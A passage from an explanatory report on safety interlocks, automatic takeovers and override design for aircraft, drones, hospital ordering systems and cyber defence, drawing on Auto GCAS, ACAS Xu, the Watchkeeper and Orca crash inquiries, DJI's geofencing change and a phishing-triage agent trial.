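Here *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *a* the rate of braking and *t* the delay before braking starts. A drone flying at 20 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers during the delay. Onboard software that reacts in 0.2 seconds adds 4 metres. A remote pilot adds 80 metres if video and commands take two seconds to travel and the pilot takes two more to react. A warning to the pilot would therefore have to come 120 metres from the obstacle, when many approaches are still harmless. Software could take over as late as 44 metres, which would interrupt far fewer harmless approaches.

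The switching rule applies this test many times a second. The software predicts where the pilot's latest command would put the drone a moment later, then checks whether braking from there would still stop it in time. If it would, the software lets the command through; otherwise the drone brakes at once from its current position, which passed the same check a moment earlier.

Engineers can work out the safe positions and speeds in advance or have the software simulate the recovery continuously during flight. Advance calculation needs little computing power on board but becomes impractical for complicated vehicles. Simulation adapts better to changing surroundings, but its predictions get less accurate the further ahead they reach. With either method, the recovery has to end in a state the vehicle can safely maintain, such as hovering for a quadcopter or circling for a fixed-wing aircraft.

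Both methods also depend on a model of how the vehicle moves. If a gust pushes the drone harder than the model allows for, the guarantee no longer holds, so designers add a buffer. A bigger buffer makes the system intervene earlier and more often when it doesn't need to.

#### Returning control

In what Hobbs and colleagues call an unlatched design, the pilot gets control back as soon as the danger passes. A pilot who still believes the bad advice will then head for the building again, and control will switch back and forth. A latched design keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a set time, a particular position or a human's decision.

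As another remedy, *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) recommends returning control only at a much safer level than the one that triggered the takeover. For example, the drone might take over at 44 metres and return control at 100. Some designs never return control. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested only permanent takeovers and left the return of control to future work.

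#### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

A takeover can be partial. Active set invariance filtering calculates, at each moment, the command closest to the operator's that still keeps the vehicle safe. If a pilot flies diagonally towards a wall, the filter might remove the motion towards the wall and keep the motion along it. This is smoother than an emergency stop but needs more computing power. An operator who barely notices the correction could also keep trusting the wrong advice that made it necessary.

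#### Which wrong advice it can catch

Run-time assurance relies on state limits, so it works the same way whether the pilot is following a faulty route planner, misreading a map or asleep. A manufacturer can also replace the route planner without having to verify the safety mechanism again.

Automatic takeover protects only against hazards that engineers can describe as limits on measurable quantities. Height above the ground is easy to measure, but no combination of speed and position would have distinguished the school at Minab from a naval building. In computer networks, engineers can set some useful limits, such as on the number of machines offline, but no physical law predicts which service will fail next.

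Limits can also conflict, such as when a drone needs to climb to miss a hill but stay low to avoid another aircraft. One approach is to deal with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, even if the drone may then cross a less important boundary, such as the edge of its permitted area. A single system that accounts for all the dangers together can find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

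Hobbs and colleagues also advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller would do the whole job, or where neither safety nor the mission is at stake. Run-time assurance adds cost and parts that can fail, and it gives attackers more to target on a connected system.

### Simplex and the aviation standard

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a sophisticated controller with a simple, trusted one and switches between them. Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system keeps the safety of the trusted controller while gaining the features of the sophisticated one. The Boeing 777 works on a similar principle, with new, elaborate software for normal flight control and a secondary controller from the older 747.

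Simplex requires proof that the monitor, the switch and the simple controller are always right, but not that the sophisticated controller is. Some designs do not require a perfect recovery function either, because if it fails to find a new safe path, the vehicle follows the last one that passed the check.

The standards organisation ASTM International published a formal version for drone makers, F3269, as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is no longer limited to unmanned aircraft. It offers assurance during operation as an alternative to assurance at the design stage, so manufacturers can use functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards. According to ASTM, the run-time components themselves must still meet the level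 of assurance set by a safety assessment.

For an interlock against wrong advice, the standard's architecture suggests assuming that the adviser will sometimes be wrong and putting the testing effort into the monitor and the recovery function. But if both read the same faulty altimeter, the recovery function's simplicity will not help. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which a separate failure monitor prevents a takeover when a sensor signal is missing or stale. This avoids a false takeover but leaves no protection until the sensor recovers.

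### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automated voice called "altitude" and then "pull up", and an instructor in another jet shouted "two recover" over the radio three times, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. With under four seconds left before impact, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force's magazine, the F-16 rolled upright and climbed by itself.

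The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had taken over. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it, and it entered service on F-16s in 2014. It works in four steps:

1. The aircraft's navigation equipment supplies its position, speed and attitude, and a database on board supplies the height of the surrounding terrain.
2. The computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now.
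3. When that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain, the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.
4. As soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain, the manoeuvre ends and the pilot has control again.

In the second step, the system predicts the recovery, not the dive the pilot is flying. A steep dive at high altitude therefore triggers nothing, because there is still plenty of room to pull out.

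#### Why preventing collisions came third

The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this order seems odd for a collision avoidance system, but report that it was critical to winning pilots' acceptance. During development, one pilot said that a single false climb would probably make pilots switch the system off, and then it would prevent no collisions.

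"Do no harm" means, among other things, that the system must not act when a component it depends on has failed, when the aircraft is refuelling in the air, or when it is flying too slowly to complete the manoeuvre. "Do not interfere" rules out activation during landing. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand or turn the system off. They can also choose between a normal mode and a low-flying mode, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection.

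In 1995, researchers tested how late the system could act by having pilots dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured the time still available at each recovery, with zero meaning that the aircraft would just scrape the ground. They settled on 1.5 seconds. With less time than that left, an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

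Acting so late also makes the trigger more accurate. When an F-16 is 1.5 seconds from the last possible recovery and the pilot has not acted, that inaction is evidence that something is wrong. Designers of other interlocks could do the same by finding out when competent operators normally act and setting the interlock to trigger just after that.

#### How many people it has saved

Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, which is probably the most recent public total. An earlier AFRL count gave 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest save in July 2020. According to Shapiro, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure before it entered service.

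These saves are persuasive individually. An unconscious pilot four seconds from the ground, for example, would almost certainly have died. But their total is an incomplete measure of how well the system works, because it leaves out false climbs and the ground collisions that equipped aircraft still had. Missing data has affected the programme before. The Air Force had a working system in the early 1990s but halted the project because of accident data. When the pilot and physician Pete Mapes reviewed the data in 2003, the study he received did not include flying hours to compare with the accidents. Once these were added, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react.

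Other air forces are adopting similar systems. The US Navy planned to start fitting one to older F/A-18 Hornets in early 2026. The system warns the pilot first, then takes over if the pilot does not respond. Seapower reports that one of two test squadrons made 16 flights over desert and mountains solely to look for false warnings and recoveries. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that newer Navy jets will follow. Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract for a similar system for its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* of 2 December 2026.

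#### What it cannot save

Auto GCAS does not detect other aircraft. AFRL attributes about 24% of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions, and its combined system for avoiding both ground and mid-air collisions still lacked a suitable data link between aircraft when AFRL described it. Auto GCAS also cannot help an aircraft that no longer has the speed or control to pull up, or a pilot who has switched it off. It will miss any obstacle that is absent from its terrain data.

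A computer failure on the aircraft may also prevent Auto GCAS from acting. After an F-16 disappeared off Taiwan's east coast in January 2026, lawmakers pressed the air force to install the system faster, and the air force expects to finish by 2028. But Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that a computer failure could have caused the crash. If that failure also affected the flight controls or navigation, Auto GCAS might not have been able to act.

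#### Why the saves say little about wrong advice

The accidents that Auto GCAS prevents mostly begin with a pilot who is unconscious, disoriented, distracted or fixed on a target. The student in Arizona was not following a bad recommendation. The system works the same way whatever the reason for a dive, so it should also stop a pilot from descending into the ground on a wrong instruction from a route planner. It would fail if the planner and Auto GCAS were using the same wrong position or terrain height.

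Unlike an unconscious pilot, a pilot who trusts wrong advice can interrupt the recovery and resume the descent. The saves therefore support the claim that a takeover can work when the operator does nothing, but they provide much less evidence that it works against an operator who is sure the machine has made a mistake.

### A hospital trial of a hard stop

There seems to be no public randomised trial that tested a block with drone pilots or network defenders. Medicine has one, and the setting is similar in that hospital doctors enter many routine orders into a computer, a few of those orders are dangerous, and some patients cannot wait for treatment.

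Strom and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, studied orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Together the drugs can cause serious bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to either a nearly complete block on the combination or the hospitals' usual practice. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug that triggered the alert within ten minutes of the alert.

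| | Alerts | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 148 | 20 (13.5%) |
| Nearly hard stop | 194 | 111 (57.2%) |

The block quadrupled the rate of desired responses, a far larger effect than most of the prompts had in the online experiments. But it also delayed treatment for four patients who needed a drug immediately (the antibiotic for two, warfarin for the other two), so the researchers ended the trial early.

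At the usual rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have led to the desired response without the block, so it changed roughly 85 decisions, with one known treatment delay for every 21 changes. Whether the benefit justified the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, but the trial measured prescribing, not bleeding. Clinicians reordered the drug after 83 of the alerts, so even this block was far from absolute.

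The trial shows that a block can change professionals' behaviour and still do unacceptable harm in exceptional cases. It cannot show how often a block would stop someone from following wrong automated advice, because the clinicians wrote the orders themselves. A security team that blocks analysts from disconnecting hospital equipment should expect a similar problem. Most of the blocked requests may be mistakes, but when ransomware reaches that equipment, an analyst will need a fast way to override the block.

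### Who should have the final say

The usual principle in aviation is that the human keeps final authority over the automation. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human–Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) object that a human may be unable to respond in time, and use conditional probability to argue that the machine should then be able to take control without permission.

The conditional probability that a pilot acts once the alarm sounds matters because it may be low even for pilots who are excellent on average. Suppose 95 of every 100 last-second ground warnings are real, and a pilot who has ignored the earlier warnings has a 10% chance of reacting in time. If the machine leaves the recovery to the pilot, about 86 of the 100 aircraft crash. If it takes over and the recovery always works, none crash, and five pilots get an unnecessary climb.

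The case for leaving the operator in control starts with dangers that nobody anticipated. In the NASA paper *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues argue that aviation still depends on people when automation fails or meets a situation its designers did not foresee. They cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of those incidents, and over 45% of the malfunctions had no checklist or procedure. US rules for airliners accordingly require equipment to let the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task".

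Neogi and colleagues also warn against giving authority to one party and responsibility to another. If a machine can steer the aircraft but the pilot answers for the result, the pilot has the extra task of monitoring the machine. They reject the common view that people are simply bad at monitoring. The report usually cited for it said only that humans are poor *passive* monitors, so the fault may lie in how designers arrange the work.

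The figures on malfunctions come from incidents that pilots rescued, so they cannot be used to estimate how often pilots made things worse. The argument for automatic takeover is also incomplete, because it assumes an accurate trigger. Lack of time alone does not justify giving the machine final authority. The Patriot crew had very little time, but a computer with that authority would have fired on its own wrong classification. Auto GCAS can reasonably take control because terrain and flight paths are predictable and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm.

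A compromise is to let the machine act first and let the human stop it. Garmin's Autoland lands a light aircraft without a pilot. In its first real emergency use, it took over a twin turboprop after the cabin lost pressure and landed it near Denver. According to AIN's *emergency autoland reshapes light aircraft market* (2026), the two pilots had put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious, but chose to leave the system in control because of cloud, mountains and ice. They had the time and information to make that choice, unlike an F-16 pilot who is 1.5 seconds from the last chance to recover the aircraft.

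### Designing the operator override

#### How hard it should be to use

An override that is too easy gives little protection, but one that takes ten minutes may delay a patient's treatment or leave a pilot fighting a faulty takeover. The effort required to override should increase with the harm a wrong action could do and decrease with the harm of waiting.

| Override | Where it fits | Main weakness |
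|---|---|---|
| Hold down a control for as long as the override should last | Takeovers in flight | Occupies a hand |
| Turn the protection off with one switch | Phases with many false interventions, such as low flying | The operator may forget to turn it back on |
| Record which listed exception applies | Blocks on urgent network actions | Operators may learn which answer works |
| Get a second person's agreement | Irreversible actions with minutes to spare | Nobody may be available |

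Requiring the operator to hold a control to override an intervention has the advantage that protection returns when they let go. Each override should cancel only the intervention in question. The master override on the British Army's Watchkeeper drone removed several protections together, and an override like that exposes the operator to dangers unrelated to the original problem.

#### Who should hold it

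An interlock against wrong advice activates when there is reason to doubt the operator's judgement, so the operator is often the wrong person to override it. If there is time, the override should belong to someone with separate evidence, such as the owner of the server that an analyst wants to erase. When there are only seconds to act, the person at the controls has to keep the override.

On a network, the override should require a different account from the analyst's everyday one. Otherwise an intruder who steals the analyst's password gets the override as well. On a remote aircraft, the designer has to assume that the radio link may fail during a takeover, so the recovery must be safe to finish even if no human can stop it.

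#### How to hand control back

Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground, which suits a fighter pilot who was briefly distracted. A pilot who is still unconscious may soon need another recovery. A remote aircraft is often safer hovering or circling until its pilot responds, provided it has enough fuel and the airspace is clear.

The operator needs to know that a takeover has started, why, and when it ends. Auto GCAS must notify the pilot at the start and end of every recovery, and it records each one for later analysis. A remote pilot also needs to know where the controls are set. If the pilot is still pushing the stick forward when the aircraft starts accepting commands again, it will dive again, so the system should wait until the stick is centred before returning control.

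The wrong advice may also still be on the screen. A route planner that sent the drone down towards a hillside will probably recommend the same descent again, and a security tool will keep marking the same server as infected. Before handing back control, the interlock should withdraw that recommendation or mark it as disputed, and show the measurement that contradicted it.

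## What the evidence shows in remote piloting

Evidence about interlocks for remote pilots comes from simulator experiments, accident inquiries and manufacturers' changes to their products. No public study seems to have counted catastrophic errors by remote pilots with and without an interlock, probably because such errors are rare. If one flight in 10,000 ended in a catastrophic error and an interlock halved that rate, researchers would need about 460,000 flights with the interlock, and as many without it, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

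Experimenters measure substitutes for real losses, such as damage to a simulated aircraft. Accident inquiries examine real losses, often second by second, but they provide little evidence about flights that an interlock saved, because investigators don't open inquiries into normal landings.

### Keeping a simulated aircraft out of danger

In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at Georgia Tech had 28 people search a simulated coastline for armed ships hiding among fishing and cargo boats. An automated pilot flew the aircraft while the participant classified the ships. The aircraft took damage whenever it entered the weapons zone around an enemy ship.

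One version of the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to steer it round the zones by setting new waypoints. The other version avoided the zones by itself, using a control barrier function, which limits how fast the aircraft may approach a boundary. If *h* is the distance to the edge of a zone, the software chooses the command closest to the planned one for which

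d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

holds for every zone at once. The function α sets the fastest permitted approach at each distance and falls to zero at the edge. If it allows a tenth of the remaining distance per minute, an aircraft 10 kilometres away can close at one kilometre a minute, but an aircraft one kilometre away can close at only 100 metres a minute and has to turn.

With few ships, participants took almost no damage with or without automatic avoidance. With more and faster ships, automatic avoidance reduced the damage, although missions took longer. It also made results more consistent. On a score from 0 to 1 that gave equal weight to damage and time, the middle half of results spanned 0.057 with avoidance and 0.163 without it.

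That measure ignores the worst quarter of results, where a catastrophe would appear. In the busiest scenario, the zones sometimes closed in and left no command that satisfied the rule for all of them. The software gave no warning, and the aircraft flew into a zone unless the participant noticed and rerouted it. Agbeyibor and colleagues report ten outlying damage scores for automatic avoidance in this scenario and attribute at least five to these failures.

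Participants may also have been less ready to step in. Under high load, 44.4% correctly answered a question about the situation after flying with automatic avoidance, compared with 70.3% without it. But one question was about how many red targets had appeared and the other was about which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships, so part of the gap may be due to one question being harder. Eye-tracking data showed that participants looked at the control station just as much with automatic avoidance as without it.

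The participants played an analyst aboard the aircraft, with no radio delay, and none had to resist a wrong recommendation. The risk was an omission error, in which they failed to change a bad route. The study therefore supports letting the software take over from a busy operator who might miss a hazard, provided the software raises an alarm and has a fallback, such as turning back, when it cannot find a safe command.

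### Automatic avoidance for large drones

ACAS Xu applies a similar idea to mid-air collisions. It is the version of ACAS X for large unmanned aircraft. The FAA sponsored the ACAS X family of systems to replace the one that now tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

Engineers do most of the calculation before the flight. For each situation *s*, meaning a combination of positions and speeds, and each possible manoeuvre *a*, a computer works out an expected cost:

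*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

*C* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that the encounter develops into situation *s*′, and the last term is the cost of the best manoeuvre from there. The sum runs over all the situations that could follow. A near-collision has a very high cost, and an unnecessary turn has a low one. About once a second in flight, the drone estimates the current situation from its sensors and looks up the manoeuvre with the lowest cost.

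Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and a turn carries a penalty of 5. If flying straight has a 1% risk of a near-collision and turning cuts that to 0.01%, the expected penalty is 100 for flying straight and 6 for turning, so the system turns. If flying straight has only a 0.02% risk, its expected penalty is 2, which is less than the penalty for turning, so the system does nothing. The trigger therefore directly balances the risk of missing a needed intervention against the risk of making an unnecessary one.

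The remote pilot can carry out the manoeuvre, or the aircraft can do so automatically, which avoids the radio link's delay. In late 2014 NASA flew an early version on a Predator B drone against crewed aircraft as a proof of concept. Engineers have also tested the system in large sets of simulated encounters. They judge it by the risk ratio, the number of near-collisions with the system divided by the number without it.

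A research version stores the scores in 45 small neural networks to save memory. In 2017, computer scientists proved mathematically that many of the required properties held for these networks. They also found an encounter, which random simulation could easily have missed, where one network violated a required property.

These tests suggest that ACAS Xu can choose a good manoeuvre when its sensors are working. Like the saves by Auto GCAS, they don't show what happens when a pilot believes a wrong display and cancels the manoeuvre.

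### The Watchkeeper crashes

The British Army's Watchkeeper is a half-tonne surveillance drone supplied by Thales UK. Its crew send commands from a ground station, but an onboard computer moves the control surfaces and lands the aircraft. Two Watchkeepers crashed in 2014 and 2015 after their crews switched off the protections that would have aborted the landing.

#### How the computer recognised the ground

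Watchkeeper had no switch on its main wheels to detect a touchdown. Such switches had sometimes failed on its predecessor, and rough landing strips made damage more likely, so Thales used software instead. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), which covers the second crash, the software worked in four steps:

1. When the laser altimeters read less than one metre, the computer opened a short window in which it could register a touchdown.
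2. Within that window, it registered one if a measure of vertical acceleration minus the rate of pitch exceeded 7. In a real landing the wheels jolt the aircraft upwards while the nose drops.
3. It checked whether the aircraft had bounced and then, once the acceleration passed another threshold, recorded it as on the ground.
4. At the point where it would normally level off to land, it lowered the nose to press the front wheel onto the runway.

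A sharp dive could pass the second test in mid-air. For example, if the nose is dropping at 12 degrees a second and the acceleration measure is −4, the result is −4 − (−12) = 8.

The computer also monitored the approach and would abort the landing and climb away for any of 20 causes. Crews could override 12 of these individually, but could disable the other eight only with the master override, which removed all 20 and left only the crew's own abort button. One of those eight triggered an abort if the aircraft had not started rolling along the runway within 2.8 seconds of the window opening, and another if the laser altimeters contradicted the satellite altitude just before landing.

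#### West Wales Airport, October 2014

The crew of the first aircraft were trying to land before a thunderstorm. FlightGlobal reports that they feared the laser altimeters would misread a wet runway and cause an unnecessary abort, so they overrode the altimeter check and then selected master override. In turbulence, the computer registered a touchdown when the drone was still 10 to 15 feet up and lowered the nose. The crew's display showed the aircraft as landed, and they learned of the crash from a radio call.

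Master override had also made it easier for the computer to register a false touchdown. If it detected an altimeter fault late in the approach while the override was on, it opened the touchdown window at 20 metres instead of one. The Defence Safety Authority found that the first aircraft was lost after a false touchdown in this larger window.

#### Boscombe Down, November 2015

The second crew were landing through fog and cloud while the ground radar that normally guides the approach was out of service. Following their reference cards, they overrode the abort for flying too close to the ground. On the first two approaches, the lasers reflected off the cloud and read less than a metre when the drone was more than 300 feet up. Each time, the touchdown window opened, the time limit expired and the computer aborted the landing.

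The crew saw the message "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT", which did not tell them that the altimeters were wrong. Less than three minutes after the second abort, they selected master override. The inquiry's data show what happened on the third approach:

| Time | True height | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|
| 15:49:46 | 362 ft | Took laser readings of 0.34 and 0.94 metres and opened the touchdown window |
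| 15:49:47 | Descending | Registered a touchdown as the nose dropped towards the glide path, then a bounce |
| 15:49:49 | About 325 ft | Passed the time limit without aborting, then recorded the aircraft as on the ground |
| 15:50:25 | 136 ft | Rejected both laser altimeters as unreliable, but kept the "on ground" record |
| 15:50:46 | 23 ft | Lowered the nose as if the aircraft had landed |
| 15:50:48 | 0 ft | Hit the runway 35 degrees nose down |

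Without master override, the computer would have aborted this approach too. The barometric and satellite altitudes were both roughly right, but the computer did not compare the laser readings with either when it opened the window. Even after it rejected the lasers, it did not recheck the result it had based on their readings. An interlock that discards a faulty sensor should also recheck every decision based on that sensor.

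#### What the crew had been taught

The crew's documents set no cloud or visibility limits for landing, and they included a routine procedure for landing through low cloud. They also described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft, a description the head of the Defence Safety Authority called untrue, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016). Thales had restricted its own landings in cloud at West Wales Airport since 2013 but had not told the Army's operators. Two of the system's override functions were also swapped, which was a known problem.

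Thales recommended in March 2015 that crews use master override when another go-around might put lives at greater risk. The inquiry judged that this crew selected it too early. The drone had at least seven hours of fuel left and the crew had more than three hours of duty time, but only about an hour of daylight remained. The captain felt under pressure to land within the allotted slot, but the airfield had no other aircraft movements planned and would probably have extended the slot.

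The crew consulted the authorising officer, who had 435 hours of experience flying Watchkeeper. However, the officer did not put on a headset and so could not discuss the problem fully. According to the Defence Safety Authority (2016), the officer had taken a general course in authorising flights but had no training specific to authorising Watchkeeper flights, and was poorly equipped to step in. The crew could also have asked the manufacturer for advice, as Royal Air Force Reaper drone crews routinely do, but did not. An engineer with the landing data might have noticed the impossible altimeter readings.

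A delay on master override would have suited this case. The interlock could have held the request until someone outside the ground station had looked at the cause of the aborts, and let the crew bypass the delay if the drone was about to endanger people. It could also have shown the laser reading beside the barometric altitude so that the crew could see the contradiction.

Automatic aborts can also be mistaken. Forces News (2019) reports that in June 2018 another Watchkeeper landed too far along the runway and its computer failed to register the touchdown. The computer aborted the landing and the drone climbed. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres, and the drone hit a tree near a school. The report does not establish whether the pilot's action made the outcome worse. The computer's mistake was the opposite of the one in the first two crashes, so a designer who makes touchdown harder to register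 to prevent crashes like those needs to check that this doesn't cause more crashes like the third.

### The Phoenix Wings Orca crash

On 25 March 2025, a 39-kilogram delivery-type drone lost power above a country park in Warwickshire and fell into a wood open to the public. Nobody was hurt. The drone, a Phoenix Wings Orca, was flying between a farm and a field beside a hospital in Coventry. Its remote pilot worked from a computer several miles away, while a safety pilot at the hospital had a hand controller for emergencies.

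The safety pilot's controller had a switch that armed or disarmed the aircraft. Disarming cut power to the motors, which made it safe for people on the ground to approach. It also disabled the parachute. The controller had a limited range, so the drone lost contact with it on the way to the farm and regained contact on the way back.

The manufacturer had foreseen that a drone might come back into range of a controller set to "disarm". Its software was supposed to ignore that setting until the switch had moved to "arm" and back again. In November 2024, the manufacturer added a filter with a 200-millisecond delay to remove occasional glitches in the controller's signal. It did not retest what happened when a drone in flight reconnected to a disarmed controller, and the filter stopped the protection from working. *PW Orca* (2025), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB),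 describes how the drone cut its motors almost as soon as it regained contact.

The safety pilot probably disarmed the controller after the landing at the farm, as the procedure required, and then did not rearm it before take-off. On earlier return flights the switch had been in the "arm" position, so the software fault had no effect. The crew's checklist did not require the two pilots to confirm that their settings matched.

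The drone held its height for a while, then stalled and fell from about 60 metres. Its parachute was designed to deploy automatically when the rate of descent exceeded 2,000 feet per minute, and the drone reached about 3,000. The AAIB concluded that the parachute would have deployed if the disarm command had not disabled it. Even then, it might not have worked fully, because the drone's manufacturer specified a minimum height of 60 metres, although the parachute's manufacturer specified 40.

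The operator had not realised that disarming the aircraft disabled the parachute. The technical manual mentioned this in the section on the parachute, but without the red text it used for warnings about the switch. According to the manufacturer, operators in eight countries flew the Orca and only this operator used a safety pilot, which the manufacturer considered unnecessary.

The crash shows how an emergency control can add a new way to fail, because the same command stopped the motors and disabled the protection against stopped motors. A better design would keep the parachute armed whenever the aircraft is airborne, block the disarm command in flight, and provide a separate command that stops the motors and releases the parachute together. The crash doesn't establish that drones are safer without a safety pilot, since it gives no information about accidents that safety pilots have prevented.

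The manufacturer has since corrected the software and told all operators about the fault. It was also considering a change that would prevent anyone from disarming the aircraft manually in flight. The operator grounded its Orcas pending a review and added a check that the two pilots' switches agree.

### Warnings in place of blocks

#### An alert that discouraged unnecessary action

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* describes an experiment in which an alert helped operators hold back, whereas most discussion of alerts is about getting operators to act. Participants remotely monitored automated vehicles through a display that showed an estimate of how likely each vehicle was to need help. When a vehicle stopped, a timer started, and a visual alert appeared after ten seconds.

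The researchers sometimes removed the alert, expecting participants to miss vehicles that needed help. Instead, participants became more likely to intervene. The researchers attribute this to the pressure people feel to do something about a stopped vehicle. They think the alert reassured participants that the system had registered the stop and that waiting was acceptable.

A similar display might help the pilot of a drone that is hovering to let another aircraft pass. But the vehicles in the experiment could safely stand still, unlike a fixed-wing drone. A reassuring alert could also keep operators waiting when the vehicle really is stuck, so a test should count both missed and unnecessary interventions.

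#### DJI's restricted zones

DJI, the Chinese drone manufacturer, has made the largest change from a block to a prompt. From 2013 its drones used satellite positioning to stop pilots from flying them into restricted areas, such as those around airports and prisons. On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss (DJI, 2025). It had begun the same change in the United Kingdom and several European Union countries a year earlier. According to DroneDJ (2025), the remaining countries were to follow from 17 November 2025, and DJI planned to close its service for unlocking restricted areas by early 2026.

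DJI says it will no longer block US users from flying partly because regulators hold the operator responsible for each flight and have not required manufacturers to block access. Since 2013, regulators have also introduced Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast an identifier like a number plate. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, DJI's policy chief, Adam Welsh, told The Verge that this gives the authorities the tools to enforce the rules.

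The blocks also stopped legitimate flights. A pilot could get instant approval from the FAA to fly near an airport but still had to wait for DJI to review a separate request, which sometimes delayed emergency services. DJI's map did not always match the FAA's, so the interlock sometimes intervened at the wrong boundary.

Delay is the strongest argument for removing the block, but DJI could in principle have kept the block, used the FAA's map and unlocked a drone automatically once the FAA had approved the flight. Remote ID is a weaker substitute because it helps the authorities find a pilot only after the drone has entered the airspace. It might deter deliberate intruders, but it cannot stop a pilot who unknowingly follows a wrong route recommendation.

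DJI wrote in January 2025 that the European change had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but it gave no figures. There still seems to be no public comparison, for any country, of incursions into restricted airspace before and after the change. Even a careful count might miss a real increase in the most serious incidents. If a country averaged two near-collisions a year and the change doubled that to four, it would still have about a 24% chance of recording two or fewer in the following year. Incursions are more common than near-collisions, so an increase in them could be detected earlier, and DJI or the regulators could compare them with the number of flights.

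### Which responses have support

The table lists the response that fits each hazard best and how far the evidence supports it for remote pilots.

| Hazard | Response | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Flying into the ground | Takeover | Strong in crewed fighters through Auto GCAS, but indirect for remote pilots |
| Colliding with another aircraft | Takeover | Moderate, from simulations and flight tests of ACAS Xu |
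| Entering a known danger zone while busy | Takeover, with an alarm if it fails | Limited to one simulator study, which did not test the alarm |
| Landing on a false sensor reading | Automatic abort, with a delay on any general override | Moderate for the abort, from the Watchkeeper inquiry; the delay is untested |
| Cutting the motors in flight by mistake | Block | Suggested by the Orca crash, with no results yet from a corrected design |
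| Intervening when a vehicle is safely waiting | Prompt | Limited to one experiment with remote vehicles |
| Entering restricted airspace | Block that opens on official approval | Untested; the effect of DJI's change to warnings is unknown |
| Firing at a wrongly identified target | Block until someone has checked independent evidence | No trial with remote pilots |

The evidence is strongest for takeovers and weakest for safeguards against misidentified targets, although wrong advice may matter most for misidentification. A useful experiment would give trained drone crews mostly correct target labels with a few wrong ones, and compare a warning with a block that prevents a strike until a second source confirms the target. It could directly count wrong strikes in simulation and the justified strikes that each interlock stopped or delayed.

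## What the evidence shows in cyber defence

An experiment with security analysts measured how far wrong advice misleads professionals, and a similar one still needs to be done with drone crews. The analysts' experiment did not include an interlock. Evidence about interlocks comes mainly from a software company's test of an automatic block and from a defensive update that crashed millions of computers in 2024.

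### False verdicts on phishing emails

Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Staff at a large company may report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that labels each report malicious or not malicious and writes a short justification. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested it on 167 security analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported, in one of three randomly assigned groups:

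- A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order, with no AI.
- An informed group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and justifications, and the emails marked malicious came first.
- A blind group of 59 had the emails in that same order but saw no verdicts and did not know that an AI had sorted them.

The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. To make a false "not malicious" verdict, Bono reversed the verdict on a phishing email and attached a justification that suited a harmless one. For example, Bono gave an email imitating Microsoft 365 the justification for a real Microsoft 365 message. Bono made false "malicious" verdicts from harmless emails in a similar way. Each analyst's 25 emails included one planted error of each kind. The informed group also learned that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious"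 verdicts are correct.

The table gives the share of emails that analysts judged wrongly.

| Email | Control group | Informed group |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly marked malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Attack, wrongly marked not malicious | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless, correctly marked not malicious | 35% | 14% |
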